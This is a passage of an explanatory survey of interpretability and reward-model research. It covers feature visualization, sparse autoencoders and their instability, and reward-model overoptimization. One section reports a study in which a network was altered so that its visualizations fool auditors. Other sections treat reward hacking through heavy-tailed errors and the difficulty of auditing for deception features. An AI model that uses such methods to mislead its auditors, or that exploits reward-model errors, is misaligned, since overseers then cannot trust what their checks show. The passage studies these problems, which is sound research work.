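A concept that no one defined in words is a better candidate for something hard to put into words. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word to mean "more probable according to Gemini". They sampled many responses from Gemini and trained the word on those to which Gemini gave a higher probability than a reference answer. The learned word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples. They didn't compare it with a written description or a search like GEPA. A search for readable prompts that used the same training examples might find a description that works as well. If a long search kept failing to find one, that would be better evidence for the claim than any of the failed translations.

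## Network features described by examples, by reconstruction and by effect

Researchers who interpret a network often start with one of its parts instead of a target, and ask what that part responds to or does. They too can collect examples or optimize, and the two methods can give different answers about the same part.

### Photographs and optimized images

In image networks, the oldest case, each unit computes a number from the picture, such as how strongly the picture matches a certain texture. To describe a unit by examples, researchers run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that give the unit its highest values. In feature visualization, they start from random noise and use gradients to adjust the pixels until the unit's value is high.

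*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, gives the main argument for optimizing, which is that it separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them. Suppose a unit detects dog fur. The photographs that activate it most will also contain eyes and lawns, because dogs have eyes and often stand on grass. An optimized image doesn't need a lawn, because adding one wouldn't raise the unit's activation.

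Without constraints, optimization mostly produces unrecognizable fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit. Researchers therefore penalize abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, require the image to keep activating the unit when shifted or rotated, or search only among images that a generative model can produce. Stronger constraints give more natural images, but they also bring back the misleading correlations found in real photographs. The most extreme constraint is to search only existing photographs for those that activate the unit most.

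The two methods work well together in one of the article's examples. A single optimized image showed eyes and curved edges, which suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, so fur texture became the better guess. The photographs that activated the unit most supported this guess, since they included a spoon with a texture and color similar to dog fur.

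*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared how well photographs and optimized images help people predict what activates a network. Participants saw reference images for part of Inception V1, a standard image network, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with optimized images. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 73% of the time with a single reference photograph and 65% of the time with a single optimized image.

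The task favors photographs because the questions were also about photographs. A participant who matches lawns to lawns will often be right even if the unit does not respond to grass. Asking people how covering part of a photograph affects the unit tests the causal argument more directly, but optimized images have shown no clear advantage on that test either.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that optimized images can be entirely misleading. They trained a small classifier to tell photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimization, and built it into Inception V1 as a switch. One modified unit copied a feather detector on photographs and a donut detector on synthetic images, so its visualization showed a donut. Modifying every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%,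 yet an auditor who relied on the visualizations would be wrong about what every unit in that layer detects. This deception requires control over the network, and it works only because optimized images are so easy to distinguish from real ones.

Ordinary networks also process optimized images and photographs differently. Geirhos and colleagues optimized an image for each class in the last layer, then compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the level between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level between photographs of different classes. The similarity between optimized images and photographs of the same class stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. An image optimized for "cat" therefore activated the "cat" unit through a largely different route from a photograph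 of a cat, much as a trained steering vector may work through a dormant pathway.

They also proved a limit on what people can learn from such images. For neural networks in general, knowing a unit's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them can't guarantee a better prediction on a new input than guessing the midpoint of those values. The proof concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the 82% that people achieved in practice. Top photographs offer no such guarantee either, since they too show only where a unit's value is high.

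### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

Single units are often poor candidates for interpretation, whichever images describe them. One unit in *Feature Visualization* responded to cats, foxes and cars. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, which looks for more meaningful directions in the activations. It has a dictionary of many thousands of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

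$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt version and $z_i$ the strength of feature $i$. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ reads the feature's strength, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds. The function $\sigma$ sets negative strengths to zero. In the common TopK version, it keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. The standard loss is

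$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i,$$

where the second term penalizes having many active features. TopK autoencoders can do without it, because $k$ already limits the number.

Nothing in this loss depends on the model's output. Suppose a feature is present in an activation with strength $s$, and its direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Its share of the loss is $(s - z)^2 + \alpha z$, which is smallest at

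$$z = \max(0,\; s - \alpha/2).$$

The autoencoder therefore leaves out any feature weaker than $\alpha/2$, even if the model's answer depends on it, and represents a strong one even if later layers don't use it. Rare features are also at a disadvantage when the dictionary has limited room. Including a direction that has strength 3 on a tenth of all tokens can lower the average squared error by up to 0.9, but by at most 0.009 if the direction appears on only one token in a thousand.

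A standard sparse autoencoder is thus a descriptive specification. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, built an optimized counterpart. They put $\hat h$ in place of $h$, ran the rest of the frozen model, and trained the autoencoder to keep the output probabilities $\hat y$ close to the original $y$:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y \,\|\, y) + \phi \sum_i z_i,$$

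with $\phi$ as the weight of the sparsity penalty. A third version also penalized differences between the original and altered activations in all later layers. The table compares three dictionaries from the middle of GPT-2 small, chosen because they harm the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
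|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard dictionary needs about two and a half times as many active features as the output-trained one to preserve the output equally well. Much of what the standard dictionary represents is therefore structure in the data that matters little for predicting the next token.

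However, when only the output was matched, the activations in later layers were much further from the original ones, which suggests that the model was reaching the same answer in a different way. Two runs with different random starting weights also produced quite different features, so the objective was underspecified. The third version largely fixed both problems. Its later activations were about as accurate as the standard dictionary's, and its features were similar between runs. Braun and colleagues found no loss of interpretability in either output-based version, although training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

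### Encoder rows as filters, decoder columns as patterns

A feature has two directions, which correspond to the filter and pattern of a linear classifier. If we fix the strengths $z$ and let the columns have any length, the decoder with the lowest squared error is

$$W_{\text{dec}} = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z)\,\mathrm{Cov}(z)^{-1}.$$

This is a regression of the activation on all the strengths at once. Each column is a pattern that describes how the activation changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. A difference of means doesn't hold the other features constant, so it also includes whatever tends to vary with the concept.

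An encoder row is a filter, because it has to read one strength from a mixture. Let $h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, where the columns $d_1$ and $d_2$ have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$. The row in their plane that reads $z_1$ without interference from $z_2$ is

$$w_1 = \frac{d_1 - c\,d_2}{1 - c^2}.$$

The row points along $d_1$ only when $c = 0$. The cosine between the row and the column is $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is 0.8 when $c = 0.6$. A dictionary with more features than dimensions can't have columns that are all perpendicular, so some difference between rows and columns is normal.

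Feature absorption makes the difference larger. It can happen when one concept implies another, as "lion" implies "starts with L". Suppose the first entry of an activation represents starting with L, and the second represents what distinguishes "lion" from other L-words. Then "lion" has the activation $(1, 1)$, and other L-words have $(1, 0)$.

A dictionary with columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ needs both features to reconstruct "lion", with strengths that sum to 2. If we replace the "lion" column with $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, that feature alone reconstructs the word with strength $\sqrt2$, or 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the merged column gives a lower sparsity penalty. The L feature must now stay off for "lion" while still responding to other L-words, and the encoder row that does this is $(1, -1)$. This row is 45° away from the L feature's column, which is still $(1, 0)$.

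*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports feature absorption in synthetic data where the true features are known. The encoder row for the general feature gains a negative component along the specific feature's direction, and the decoder column for the specific feature combines both directions. Absorption also occurs in TopK autoencoders and, in a weaker form, when the two features overlap only partly.

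Researchers measure absorption in language models using the first letters of words because the correct answers are known. *Tree SAE* (2026) summarizes the procedure: researchers fit a linear model to find the direction for a letter, find the dictionary features that best detect that letter, and count the words on which those features fail.

Absorption affects monitoring and steering differently. The top examples of the L feature would all be L-words, and adding its column would still push the model toward an initial L. But a monitor based on the feature would miss "lion", and switching the feature off would not affect the L in "lion".

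### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Tens of thousands of features are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have language models label them. They usually show the model the passages in which a feature is strongest. Those passages depend on the feature's encoder row, while the effect of turning the feature up depends on its decoder column and the later layers.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates most strongly on passages about competition in business and finance. Turning the feature up makes the model write about war. Both descriptions are right, since the feature promotes "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars. But someone who read only a description based on those passages, and turned up the feature to get text about business,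 would be surprised to get text about war.

They compared input labels with two kinds of output label. The first is based on the tokens that the decoder column promotes when the model's final matrix converts it directly into token scores. The second is based on the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is turned up on 32 random passages. In both cases, a language model writes the label from the list of tokens.

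Each label was tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the second five. In the output test, a judge model was given the label and three sets of texts, one written with this feature amplified and the other two each written with a different random feature amplified. The judge had to pick the set that matched the label.

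Input labels usually did better on the input test and output labels on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15% to 30%. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels by hand for 100 features:

| Relation between input and output label | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
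| Output label is a more general version | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They considered only labels that had passed both tests, so the share of matching labels among all features could well be different.

Input labels also depend on the collection of text. Some features seem dead because no passage in the collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output descriptions to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the seemingly dead features they tested in the residual stream (the running sum between layers) and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker followed by a single token, so they are weak evidence that these features matter in ordinary text.

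Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the distinction with two scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder column promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how probable the best-ranked token on the list becomes when they amplify the feature after a neutral opening, "In my experience,". In Gemma 2, few features score highly on both. Input scores are high in the first half of the layers, and output scores are high in the last third.

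One early feature responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The label describes what the feature detects but does not describe what it makes the model write. A later feature with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 makes the model write fluent sentences about hair.

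Choosing features by output score improves steering, but by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report over AxBench's scores for sparse autoencoders. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the score rose from AxBench's 0.19 to 0.55 at layer 20, and from 0.14 to 0.47 at layer 31. But their own setup already scored 0.29 and 0.39 without selecting features this way, so most of the gain at layer 31 came from something else. Written prompts scored about 1.07 at both layers.

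Features that pass a test of output effect may still steer poorly. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first picks features that are active on many more task prompts than neutral ones, then discards those that barely change the output. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features at layer 20 and 46% of those at layer 36 produced no response at any strength tested. This counts against the idea that features in later layers are better for steering, but the two papers scale their interventions differently.

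### Ranking features by mean difference

A simple way to find the features behind a behavior is to rank them by the difference of means in their strength. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) tested how well such a ranking predicts which features affect the model.

They fine-tuned three open models on questions and answers, varying the share of facts the model did not already know from 0 to 100% in seven steps. Learning unknown facts made the models worse at recalling facts they already knew. Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.3% of questions correctly after training on known facts and 17.8% after training on unknown ones.

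MoRFI looks for features whose average strength rises or falls steadily over the seven mixtures. It repeats the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and keeps only features among the 1,000 most changed in every resample. It then steers the damaged model along each remaining feature's decoder column and keeps those that raise accuracy most. Steering along the best feature raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%. Across models, 72% to 87% of the facts recovered this way were ones that the model trained on known facts could also answer.

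Dimakopoulos and colleagues ranked features by mean difference and took a list of the same length as MoRFI's. The two lists shared only 18% to 41% of their features. In each model, they then tested the 40 highest-ranked rising features and the 40 highest-ranked falling features that MoRFI had rejected, steering each in both directions. Accuracy improved in only 11% of the tests on Llama, 24% on Gemma and 33% on Mistral. Five of the twelve features that MoRFI ultimately highlighted were missing from the mean-difference lists.

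The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mean difference. It leaves out the features that both methods selected, which may include the best ones. It also compares MoRFI features that had already been selected by steering, from 160 to 713 candidates, with 40 features that had not been screened this way. The experiment shows that a large mean difference predicts a feature's effect poorly. To show that a steady trend predicts it better, one would compare the success rates of all the candidates from both methods at the same steering strength.

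The best feature for Llama had become weaker as the share of unknown facts grew, yet weakening it further improved the model, so the direction of a feature's change didn't reliably show which way to steer it. The steering vectors were also about two to four times as long as the whole average shift that fine-tuning had caused at that layer. They therefore didn't restore the original activations, and the features that worked may not have caused the damage.

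Summing all the differences into one vector gave more predictable results. Subtracting that vector raised accuracy in all three models, though mostly by less than the best single features did. The ranking may therefore be more useful for describing a shift across many features than for identifying a single one.

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used mean differences in this combined way. They kept the features with the largest differences, set the others to zero, rebuilt the activations and computed a steering vector from them. With 1,000 of 131,072 features kept, the average success rate over six behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 20% to 23%. The gain is small, was measured on only 50 prompts per behavior, and disappeared when they kept 5,000 features. It doesn't conflict with the MoRFI result,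 because removing thousands of small, noisy differences can help even if many of the large ones do nothing on their own.

Part of the problem may be that a dictionary can split one concept across several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several methods and tasks, that using only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behavior tended to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbors could improve the selection.

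### Different seeds, different features

Labels, rankings and steering experiments all take the dictionary's features as given. Some researchers hope that these features are the model's own units of computation. If they are, retraining the autoencoder on the same data should find them again. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats this consistency between runs as a prerequisite, because two runs that produce different features can't both have found the true ones.

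*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. It paired the features of two dictionaries one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder row and decoder column each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The shared fraction was lower for larger dictionaries, and lower for TopK autoencoders than for those with the standard sparsity penalty.

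One of the features with no counterpart in the other dictionary still had a clear and accurate label: abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can produce features with plausible labels.

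Their own results support a more favorable view. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The figure is higher partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching standard was looser, comparing only decoder columns.

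Removing a set of stable features also harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to offset the unstable features' lower frequency. Labels for unstable features tended to describe superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them and in 11% of the labels for stable features.

Unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane. Three dictionary columns 120° apart can reconstruct every point on it. Rotating all three by 60° doesn't change the loss, but no new column has a cosine above 0.5 with an old one. Every feature would count as unstable, although both dictionaries describe the same plane. This would be evidence against treating each feature as a unit, but not against treating the plane as one.

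Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Unstable features from different runs concentrated in similar regions of activation space, and a classifier trained to recognize unstable columns in one run worked almost as well on another. However, the effective dimension of these regions was about 60% of the total, so even a random direction would fall mostly inside a region of that size.

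Stability may also be predictable without training many dictionaries. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted it from six statistics of a single TopK run. The best predictor was how crowded a feature's surroundings were. Features in dense regions were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. The matching rule could partly explain this, because if another run has many columns in the same region, one of them is more likely to pass the similarity threshold by chance.

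Reproducible features and good performance are separate goals, a distinction *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also draws. Braun and colleagues' output-trained dictionaries preserved the model's predictions with few features, but their features differed from run to run. Someone who wants a feature that steers a model can test whether it works, and it doesn't matter whether training with another seed would have produced it.

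Seed dependence is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a complete list of a model's features, for example to check that it has none for deception. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. A feature's absence from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. The GPT-2 results are somewhat reassuring because the seed-dependent features had little effect on average. But those features were also active less than half as often as stable ones, and a feature for deception might also be rarely active in ordinary text.

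## Reward models and what they favor under optimization

A reward model describes people's preferences among the responses that annotators saw. Its optimized counterpart is the response with the highest score, and a policy trained on the score moves toward that response. The score may greatly overestimate how much people like the response.

### Turning choices into scores

To collect preference data, developers show annotators a prompt with two responses, $a$ and $b$, and record which one they choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to scores. If the responses have scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses $a$ is

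$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights to lower

$$L = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}).$$

If 80% of annotators choose $a$ over $b$, the loss is lowest when $r(a) - r(b) = \ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. The score difference reflects how often people choose $a$, not how much better they find it.

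In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell worked out what the scores converge to when there are many responses. They assumed unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and scores that can take any value. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who choose $a$ over $b$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $r(a)$ is zero when

$$\sum_b P(a \succ b) = \sum_b p(a,b).$$

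The fit therefore matches each response's predicted average win rate to its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by their average win rate. A Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates a point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot, produces the same ranking.

### When annotators disagree

Ranking answers by average win rate can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the information gives users an average benefit of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units. But four in five users prefer the answer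 that omits it, so the answer that includes it scores 1.39 lower, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the information out.

Income is hidden context here because it affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model. More data of the same kind would not help, because no method that uses only the choices can distinguish this case from one in which low-income users gain only 2 units. In that case, every user would make the same choice as before, but including the information would be worth −0.4 on average. Ordinary noise is less of a problem. If annotators' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution for every response, the scores do rank responses by average benefit.

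Instructions to annotators can also be hidden context. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness judgments, one on the harmlessness judgments, and one on both. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

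| Training data | Harmful response scores higher | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's scores reflect a compromise that was in neither set of instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, which tends to be wide where the standards conflict. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of this distribution reduced the first figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

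### The best of 1,000 responses

A reward model can also cause problems when its scores are right on average. Suppose each response's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. We sample 1,000 responses and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling.

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the top score averages $3.24 \times \sqrt2$, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each makes up half of it. The winning response is truly worth only about 2.3. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the general formula. If value $V$ and error $E$ are independent and normal with mean zero, then

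$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{score} = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}\, s.$$

The error averages zero over all 1,000 responses, so a check on typical responses would find no bias. The bias of 2.3 comes entirely from choosing the response with the highest score. The loss is smaller than the bias, because even a perfect reward model would have led to a response worth only 3.24.

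With a million samples, the top score averages 6.9, and the true value of that response averages 3.4. The score overstates the value by more than before, but the response is still better on average than the top-scoring one from 1,000 samples. Under these assumptions, further optimization always raises the average true value, but by less than it raises the score.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Further optimization can stop helping when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c > 0$. Extreme errors are more common under such a distribution than under a light-tailed one, such as the normal distribution.

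If the true values stay normal but the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for every $t \ge 1$, the largest error among 1,000 responses is typically around 32, while the largest true value is about 3.2. The response with the largest error therefore almost always scores highest. The true value of the highest-scoring response averages about 0.1, compared with 2.3 when the error is also normal. With a million responses, the largest error is around 1,000, and the average true value of the highest-scoring response is almost exactly zero, the same as for a response picked at random. As the number of responses grows, this average rises at first and then falls back toward zero.

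*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of both cases. If errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected value back to the average of unselected responses. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

Reinforcement learning can exploit heavy tails even when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point in KL divergence. In the example above, giving a total probability of 0.001 to responses with errors over 1,000 raises the average score by about 2 but increases the KL divergence by less than 0.01.

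Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in two open models. For the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, scores on 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal. A gradient-guided search for high-scoring token sequences did not find scores high enough to make the low-KL strategy work. The best sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

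Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but this is reassuring only if the errors are also independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely. If padding raises a response's score but makes the response worse, selecting for high scores favors responses with both large errors and low value. The true value can then fall below its starting point, which doesn't happen in either of the examples above.

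### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. Asking people to judge responses at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They used this "gold" model to label the better response in each pair, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

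The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 and $d = 2.4$.

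The independent normal errors in the earlier example would produce only the rising part of the best-of-$n$ curve. The largest of $n$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which is nearly proportional to $d$ when $n$ is large. This explains the term $\alpha d$ but not the term $-\beta d^2$, which could, for example, come from errors that depend on value.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted results well up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's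 choices barely better than chance.

Using a gold model in place of people is convenient, but it limits the conclusions because the gold and proxy models were both built on GPT-3 and may share flaws that don't show up in the gold score.

Later work extended these results in two directions. One was to cover methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that these methods also overoptimize, and that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

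The other extension concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. They assume that the true values of responses are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, annotators see at most $2M$ responses, so the data contain no information about the value of any others. If only a share $p$ of responses suits a given prompt, the policy is choosing among about $2pM$ candidates, and the best of them is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ above average. Separately, a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, these limits give

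$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit. The model also implies that data has sharply diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises it by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the role of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The fit remained good when noise changed a third of the labels.

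The experiment clearly shows that returns diminish, but for the smallest proxy it can't distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$, which explained 99.0%. The formula gives a ceiling and doesn't predict how far quality falls if optimization continues past the peak.

### The highest- and lowest-scoring words

Gao and colleagues tracked average quality as optimization continued. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined the responses with extreme scores. They gave ten open reward models that performed well on the RewardBench benchmark the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Each vocabulary had at most about 256,000 tokens, so they could find the exact optimum without a search algorithm.

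Two reward models from the same developer differed greatly in what they scored highest and lowest. One, built on Gemma 2, gave top scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "sonder" (the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own). It gave most of its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The other, built on Llama 3.2, scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

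The token with the second-lowest score in the Llama-based model was "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses of the training data. If so, the reward model has learned to give low scores to words that accompany bad responses, much as a difference of means includes whatever varies with a concept. A policy trained on these scores could learn to avoid mentioning these groups at all.

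Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human preferences from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had about 1.8 million choices among roughly 7,500 items. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, $\tau$ was 0.29 between a reward model and the website's visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, this is agreement on about 65% and 78% of pairs, respectively.

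Visitors ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank across the reward models was 320. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. Models that do well on the same benchmark can therefore give a policy quite different targets.

Agreement with people was lower within visitors' 100 highest-ranked items ($\tau$ = 0.19) and lower still within the bottom 100 ($\tau$ = 0.08). Some drop is expected, because ordering 100 items of similar rank is harder than ordering the whole list. The difference between top and bottom is more informative, and Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models are less sensitive to differences among bad responses because annotators usually say which response is better. That would be a weakness in a model meant to discourage harmful responses.

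They also found that word frequency, which has little to do with quality, was a source of error. More common words scored higher in all ten models when the question was about the "best thing ever", and in seven when it was about the "worst thing ever". Positive words are more common in English, which might explain the first result but not the second.

One-word answers are unlike most responses that reward models train on, and a policy would rarely write them. The website also showed pictures and asked a different question, so the gap between models and people may overstate the models' errors. The disagreement between models is harder to dismiss, because all ten scored the same answers to the same question.

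### Putting preferences into words

A list of extreme responses shows what optimizing a score produces, but not the standard behind the score. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tries to recover such a standard from preference data as a "constitution", a short list of written principles. A language model proposes principles that could explain annotators' choices between pairs of responses. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each one predicts the choices. The paper measures success by how often a language model that reads the constitution makes the same choices as the annotators.

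Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using three preference datasets and six language model setups. A language model that read the constitution matched 64.5% of the original choices on new pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Filtering out weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised this to only 65.5%.

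As a rough comparison, the reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on helpfulness choices picked the preferred response 72.6% of the time. If the datasets were equally difficult, the written principles would recover about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. But the datasets differ, so a proper test would fit a reward model and a constitution to the same choices.

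Some of that recovery may come from how the model interprets the constitution. A list of principles doesn't determine which response is better when one principle favors the more accurate response and another the shorter one. Clifford and colleagues compared the language model's overall judgment with a simple vote in which each applicable principle counts once. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs with the original principles and 78% with the improved ones. Language models also differ in how they interpret the same principle. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favored about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated runs of the same model.

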